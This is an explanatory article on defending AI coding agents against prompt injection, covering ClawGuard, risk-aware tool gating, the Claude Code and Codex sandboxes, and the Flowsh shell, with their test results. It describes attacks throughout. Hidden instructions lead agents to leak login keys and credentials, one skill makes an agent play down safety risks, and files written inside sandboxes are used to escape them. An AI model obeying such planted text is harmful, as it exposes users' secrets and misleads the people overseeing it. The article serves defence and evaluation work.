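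These estimates may be too pessimistic. The researchers searched for typical markers of shell constructs, even inside embedded programs, so some calls were simpler for Bash than the percentages suggest. An agent might also write more plain commands if it knew they would run without a prompt.

### ClawGuard: limits written for one request

Even a fixed set of typed tools can give an agent more authority than it needs. The 60 tools for TheAgentCompany include some that delete files and projects, which an agent summarizing a document doesn't need. Two proposals from 2026 are designed to give an agent only the authority each task requires.

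*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which works with OpenClaw, derives the limits from the user's request. Before the agent uses any tool, ClawGuard has the agent's own model write rules for the task, covering the files the agent may use, the internet addresses it may contact, and the tools and commands it may run. The user can correct these rules before confirming them. Separate base rules, which forbid things like reading saved login keys, always apply and override the task rules.

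Suppose the user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The rules allow the blog's address, the folder, and tools for fetching, reading and writing, but forbid the shell. In the researchers' example, one post contains hidden instructions to send the user's login key to a stranger, and the agent obeys by requesting a shell command. ClawGuard blocks the command for two independent reasons: the task doesn't allow a shell, and the base rules protect the key.

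ClawGuard checks every file, address and command it finds in a tool call. It blocks the call if any is forbidden, runs it if all are allowed, and otherwise asks the user. It also removes passwords and similar secrets from what the agent sends and receives, and it has a language model inspect each skill (a reusable file of instructions and scripts) before the agent first uses it.

The researchers tested ClawGuard with five models and 1,734 attack scenarios from six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks hid instructions in web pages, files and similar content. Even without ClawGuard, the agents withstood at least 92% of these attacks, so there was little to improve. Attacks hidden in skills and MCP tools were more dangerous:

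| Where the attack was hidden | Attacks prevented without ClawGuard | Attacks prevented with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCP tools, first benchmark | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCP tools, second benchmark | 75.9% | 94.2% |

In these tests, ClawGuard automatically refused every action that it would otherwise have referred to the user. Under the same policy, agents kept 87.4% of their usual success on ordinary tasks. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised this to 95.1%, but the researchers didn't test attacks with a person giving the approvals, so the protection in the table corresponds to the 87.4% figure. With real users, approval fatigue could weaken the protection.

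ClawGuard assumes that the model writing the rules has seen only the user's request. If so, a malicious web page can't influence the rules, because the agent hasn't read it yet. But agent products usually load tool descriptions before the first call, and attackers can hide instructions in those too. ClawGuard therefore has to keep the descriptions from the model while it writes the rules.

The model also has to predict what the task will require. This is easy for the blog posts but harder for a request such as "find out why the tests fail", where the agent learns what it needs along the way. Better models seem to write better rules. With no approvals allowed, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its usual success and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%. Zhao and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how precise the rules were. They also tested suspicious skills from a public collection. For the model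 that did worst against data theft, ClawGuard raised the share of attacks prevented from 41% to only 67%.

Some of the remaining attacks broke no rule about files, addresses or commands. In one, a skill told an agent to play down safety risks when it evaluated an AI system. The agent could comply using only tools the task allowed, and the harm was in what it wrote.

ClawGuard is also less reliable when a task needs a shell, as most programming tasks do. It then matches patterns against the text of each command, so it has the same parsing problems as Claude Code and OpenClaw. It sends a command to the user if the command looks disguised, but this only works when it detects the disguise.

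### Hiding risky tools until the agent needs them

ClawGuard can block a forbidden action after an agent requests it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) instead proposes risk-aware causal gating, which hides risky tools from the agent until they are needed. This method depends on the agent product refusing calls to hidden tools.

Each tool has a contract that lists the facts the tool needs before it can run, the facts it produces, and its risk level (low, medium or high). For a risky tool, the contract also lists the authorization required, such as confirmation of an email's recipient. At each step, the system plans a route from the known facts to the user's goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. The system hides a risky tool until its authorization is in place.

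Suppose the user writes, "Reply to Dana's email about the budget and send it." The agent first sees a tool for finding emails, then one for reading them, then one for drafting a reply. The tool for sending appears only after the recipient is confirmed. If the user had asked only for a summary, the sending tool would not have appeared.

The system chooses a route by adding its cost to a penalty for risk:

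score = number of steps + λ × total risk

The system chooses the route with the lowest score. A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The researchers recommend setting λ, the weight given to risk, to 2. With that setting, a shortcut with one high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and a route with four low-risk steps scores 4, so the system takes the longer, safer route.

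With λ at 0.5, the shortcut scores 3 and wins. It still isn't authorized, so the system hides the tool and the agent gets stuck. In the researchers' tests, half of the tasks that needed authorization failed because of this setting. A poorly chosen λ therefore makes the agent less useful but doesn't expose unauthorized tools.

If authorization is missing, the system looks for a trusted tool that can obtain it, such as one that asks the user to confirm. If there isn't one, it keeps the risky tool hidden and asks for help.

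The tests used 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool was tempting before it was authorized or when it wasn't needed. The researchers first used a simple scripted agent that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With all the tools visible, every attack succeeded. An earlier method, which showed only useful tools but ignored risk, reduced the attack success rate to 25%. Risk-aware gating reduced it to zero, and the agent still completed every task.

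The researchers then compared the last two methods using seven commercially hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. The rate of injected high-risk calls again fell from 25% to zero with every model. It started at 25% because the researchers had built a risky shortcut into exactly 20 of the 80 tasks, and it fell to zero because no model can call a tool that the system withholds. The tests confirm that the method works as designed, but they don't show how often it would help with real tools. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks and attacks themselves, and they consider the lack of an independent benchmark the most important gap in their evidence.

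People write the contracts here, whereas ClawGuard relies on a model to write the rules. Two people labelled the risk of each tool and chose the higher level when they disagreed. A mistake can still expose a dangerous tool, and a company with thousands of tools would have many labels to keep up to date.

The method also assumes that outsiders can't create an authorization. When the researchers let injected text create one, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. This assumption may be hard to satisfy in practice. In the benchmark, reading an email can itself confirm the recipient, using what the researchers describe as verified metadata. Developers of a real email product would have to decide whether that is good enough evidence or the product should ask the user.

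Gating doesn't check the values an agent gives a visible tool, so the tool's own code still has to do that. Gating also does little for an agent that works through a shell, because the shell would count as one high-risk tool, and revealing it for a single step would reveal every program the agent can run. Gating needs a set of narrow tools, so a developer who adopts it may have to accept some of the performance loss that Mak and colleagues measured.

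## Judging what a command does: sandboxes and the Flowsh shell

Continue's evaluator and CARE both try to predict a command's effects from its text. A developer can instead let the command run while controlling which files it opens, which servers it contacts and what changes it leaves behind. This avoids most of the parsing problem, because by the time a program tries to open a file, Bash has expanded the variables and the program has interpreted its options.

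### How the operating system confines a program

A program must go through the kernel to open a file or connect to a server, and the kernel can deny the request. A sandbox makes the kernel apply stricter limits to one command than to the rest of the user's account. On Linux, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use bubblewrap, a tool that starts the command with its own restricted view of the computer's files. On macOS, they use the built-in Seatbelt framework.

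Claude Code's sandbox also blocks the command's network access, except for a connection to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on. The proxy checks each requested server's name against a list. Some programs, including most database clients, can't use a proxy, so they fail even when the list allows their server.

The limits also cover any script or program the command starts, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the sandbox. Sudo's noexec and intercept options control whether one program may start another, but a sandbox also controls what both programs can do to files.

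Suppose an agent runs `find` in a sandbox that allows writing only in the project folder and blocks network access. An attacker who gets `find` to delete files or start a second program can damage the project, but can't change files elsewhere or send anything out. Anthropic says the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

Everything inside the boundary remains at risk, though, which is the sound part of Adversa AI's objection to containers.

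### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The list of permitted servers starts empty, and in Manual mode Claude Code prompts the user about each new one.

Reading is much less restricted. A sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files of saved passwords and keys, unless the user names the files to hide. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent saved cloud credentials to an outside server. The request came from the user, so a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits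 on file access and network traffic would have helped.

Users can also mask a password. On Linux, the command then receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real password only in requests to servers the user has chosen. This lets the command log in to a service without holding the password.

Some files in the project folder stay write-protected, including Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. A command that could change these files might grant itself more permissions or leave code for another program to run outside the sandbox.

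In auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, and Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. Deny rules still apply, and so do ask rules for particular commands. A command that begins by setting an environment variable also goes through the usual permission check, because the variable could change which program runs. Users can instead choose regular mode, which keeps all the usual prompts.

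Commands can still leave the sandbox in two ways. Some programs, such as the container tool Docker, don't work inside it, so a user can list commands to run outside with full access. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may also ask to retry it outside. In Manual mode the user normally has to approve the retry, but Anthropic warns that an allow rule matching the command approves it too. Someone who has allowed every Python program, as many Claude Code users have, may have unknowingly allowed Python to run outside the sandbox.

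Both exits depend on matching a command's text, which a sandbox is supposed to make unnecessary. A user or administrator can turn off the retry and can also make Claude Code refuse to start if the sandbox is unavailable. By default, it runs without one, including on Windows, where the sandbox works only if the user runs Claude Code inside a Linux environment.

The boundary covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it, much as Antigravity's file search ran outside Secure Mode. To put everything inside one boundary, users have to run Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine.

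### Codex's sandbox

Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its sandbox is on from the start, and commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace (the project folder and temporary folders). Git's data and Codex's own settings stay read-only. If the folder isn't under version control, where mistakes are harder to undo, Codex recommends making the whole project read-only.

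Codex asks for permission before it crosses the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, describes three modes. In the standard mode, the user answers these requests. In auto-review, a separate agent answers them, and the sandbox stays the same. Full access removes the boundary and the requests, so Codex can edit any file and use the network freely.

OpenAI explains that the reviewing agent considers what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. It looks for signs of data theft, password searches, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Actions inside the sandbox get no extra review, so the reviewer's mistakes affect only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

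Turning on the network can remove more protection than a user expects. Under Codex's older settings, doing so gives commands unrestricted network access unless the user also turns on a proxy with a list of permitted servers. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, its network policy allows expected servers, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer beta system in which a named profile sets limits on both file and network access. For example, a profile can make a project writable but hide the files in it that contain passwords. If the operating system can't enforce a profile, Codex refuses to run the command.

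### What a list of servers can't settle

Cutting off the network protects private files well, but agents often need the network to install software or read documentation. The usual compromise is an allowlist of servers, which failed in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Anthropic chose this stronger boundary because office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands. The allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because Cowork can't work without them. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's files through those servers to someone else's Anthropic account.

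The sandbox had enforced its limits correctly, and removing the allowlist entry would have broken the product. Anthropic instead added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine. Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Permitting a server, like permitting a program by name, permits everything anyone can do with it.

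Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, make a more general objection to lists of servers to allow or block. Fetching a web address is usually harmless, but not if the address contains confidential text. A list that always allows the server would let that text out, while one that always blocks it would also stop the harmless requests. The right decision depends on what the command and the agent have already read, which a list of servers doesn't record.

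### Flowsh: labels that follow the data

Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere developed Flowsh, an experimental shell for AI agents. It uses information-flow control, a method from the 1970s that labels data and carries the labels along as programs use the data.

In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, each label records whether the data is trusted and whether it is public or limited to listed readers. If a command combines several sources, the result is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cal may read one file and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

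Flowsh runs each command in a bubblewrap sandbox, where the command can exchange data with the rest of the computer only through files and a network proxy. The command starts with the label of the agent's context, which covers everything the model has read so far. If that includes a stranger's web page, the command starts as untrusted, because the page may have influenced what the agent chose to run.

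While the command runs, a monitor in the Linux kernel records every file that it opens, including files opened by other programs it starts. The monitor identifies the file itself and not the name the command used, so a link with a misleading name makes no difference. The proxy records every server the command contacts. Flowsh adds all their labels to the command's label:

command's label = agent's context ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted

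The symbol ⊔ stands for the combining rule above. If the agent inserts stored data into a command without reading it, Flowsh also adds that data's label.

Flowsh checks each network request before the proxy sends it, because nobody can take back what a server has received. It even checks requests that only read a page, since the address can carry data. If the rules forbid a request, the proxy blocks it and the command continues. The agent can then ask the user to approve that server for another attempt.

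Changes to files can wait, so Flowsh keeps them in a separate layer until the command has finished. The command can use them there, but other programs on the computer can't. If the rules permit every change, Flowsh applies them all. Otherwise it lists the files in question and asks the user to accept or reject all the changes together, because applying only some of them could leave the project inconsistent. Flowsh stores the command's label with each changed file, so a command that reads the file weeks later inherits the label.

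In the tests, a trusted command could change any file. An untrusted one could write only to the project and temporary folders, but not to protected files there, such as Git's hooks. A command could contact a server if it was trusted or if everything it had read was public.

These rules let private data leave as long as no untrusted source could have influenced the decision. Without this exception, many ordinary tasks would need approval. But the exception means Flowsh wouldn't stop an agent that sent out a trusted private file by mistake. Users can remove it if they accept more approval prompts.

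### A comparison with published papers

Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find published work on a topic and compare it with a confidential project. Suppose the project's design document is trusted but only the research team may read it, while anything from the web is untrusted and public. Under the rules used in the tests, Flowsh would treat the agent's commands like this:

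| Step | Command's label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Download a paper after a web search | Untrusted, public | The proxy sends the request, and Flowsh saves the paper in the project folder |
| Compare the paper with the design document and save notes | Untrusted, research team only | Flowsh saves the notes in the project folder |
| Download another paper | Untrusted, research team only | The proxy blocks the request until the user approves it |

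The two downloads may use the same program and the same server, so a fixed allowlist would treat them the same way. But by the second download, the agent has read both a stranger's text and a private document, and the request could include the document's contents. In this example the prompt is a false alarm. An agent that downloaded all the papers before opening the design document would have finished without any prompts.

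In the researchers' attack on this task, one of the papers contains an instruction to install a malicious program. Flowsh asks the user for approval because the command is untrusted and would change files outside the project and send private data to a server. Its prompt lists those effects, whereas an ordinary approval prompt would show only the command.

### How Flowsh performed

Kim and colleagues wrote 17 office and programming tasks involving email, calendars, code and research papers. They made 19 attack tasks from these by hiding instructions in material the agent had to read. They also used the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol attempted each task three times with each defence.

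The attacks were unusually severe because the researchers let the attacker choose everything the model wrote once the hidden instructions reached it. The results therefore don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists prompt injection.

The researchers compared Flowsh with four other defences. The lax sandbox allowed everything. The standard sandbox copied Claude Code's file protections and the list of servers from its cloud version. The strict sandbox blocked all writing and let commands contact only package repositories, which distribute software. Simple labelling tracked what the agent had read but not what its commands did, so it needed approval for every command.

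The researchers ran everything twice, once with no approver and once with a perfect approver, who rejected every request influenced by an attack and accepted the rest. With the perfect approver, no attack succeeded against any of the defences. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the average number of approval requests per completed task in brackets.

| Defence | Office tasks, perfect approver | Terminal-Bench, perfect approver | Office tasks, no approver | Terminal-Bench, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver |
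|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% (6.7) | 77.5% (9.7) | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% (5.7) | 64.4% (10.0) | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% (0) | 1.9% (0) | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Simple labelling | 60.8% (1.8) | 67.8% (9.4) | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% (1.2) | 67.8% (0.4) | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

With an approver, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the lax sandbox on the office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. This comparison overstates Flowsh's advantage, because the researchers made the lax and standard sandboxes request approval before every shell command, even one that only read a file. Claude Code's existing list of read-only commands would remove some of those prompts.

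The timing of the prompts may matter more than their number. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first prompt was about the attack itself, so harmless prompts wouldn't have worn the user down beforehand. But real users are far from perfect at approving prompts, as Anthropic's study with paid testers showed. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether the extra information in Flowsh's prompts helps people decide.

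Without an approver, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks that reached a model and completed every run of an office task that didn't combine untrusted and private data. When a task needed both, it completed 6 of 27 runs, compared with 21 when the perfect approver was available. Flowsh can identify this risky combination much more precisely than a fixed sandbox, but someone still has to decide whether a particular case is acceptable.

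The standard sandbox did better on unattended office tasks, completing 76.5% and stopping all but 3 of 39 attacks. Some users may find that a reasonable trade. But every data theft in the tests used the attacker's own server, which an allowlist is good at blocking. An attack through a permitted server, as in Cowork, would probably have succeeded more often.

### Costs and limits

Flowsh took between 412 and 982 milliseconds to run a simple command, compared with 61 to 78 for the lax sandbox. Over whole tasks, agents took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh and used 17% to 55% more tokens. Some of the extra tokens came from longer instructions explaining the labels to the model.

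Flowsh ends every program when the command that started it finishes, so an agent can't start a server with one command and test it with the next. This caused 21 of Flowsh's 86 failures on Terminal-Bench with an approver. Flowsh also supports only the most common kind of network connection, and the prototype runs only on Linux.

Flowsh labels data cautiously and sometimes wrongly. If a command opens a private file, Flowsh treats everything the command produces as private, even a file it wrote before opening the private one. It also gives each server a single label, although a site such as GitHub holds material from millions of people. Tracking data inside each program would be more precise, but would require separate work for each programming language and could slow programs down.

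Someone also has to assign the initial labels. The researchers chose them to suit each office task, and ordinary users may choose less carefully. The researchers also marked package repositories as trusted, so a malicious package from one of them would count as trusted too. Because untrusted commands can write to the project folder, an attack could still damage most of the user's work there.

### Files that outlive the sandbox

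Fadilpašić (July 2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that attackers could get around the sandboxes of leading coding agents because programs outside a sandbox may trust files written inside it.

Developers should treat any file written in a sandbox as untrusted, even after the command has ended. Programs outside the sandbox shouldn't run the file or load settings from it until a person or a separate check has approved it. Anthropic applied a similar rule to Claude Code after three reports that it acted on a downloaded project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

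Claude Code and Codex apply part of this rule by write-protecting some files, but only those a developer has thought to list. Other files can't be protected because the agent's job is to change them. OpenAI warns that scripts and build steps written in the sandbox may later run outside it, with more access than the agent had. It is safest to run the project's build and tests in the sandbox too, at least until someone has reviewed the changes.

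Flowsh's stored labels help with this only when commands run inside Flowsh. If an agent runs a build script there that an untrusted command wrote, Flowsh treats the build as untrusted too. But if the user runs the same script from an ordinary terminal, nothing checks the label, and the script runs with all the user's rights.
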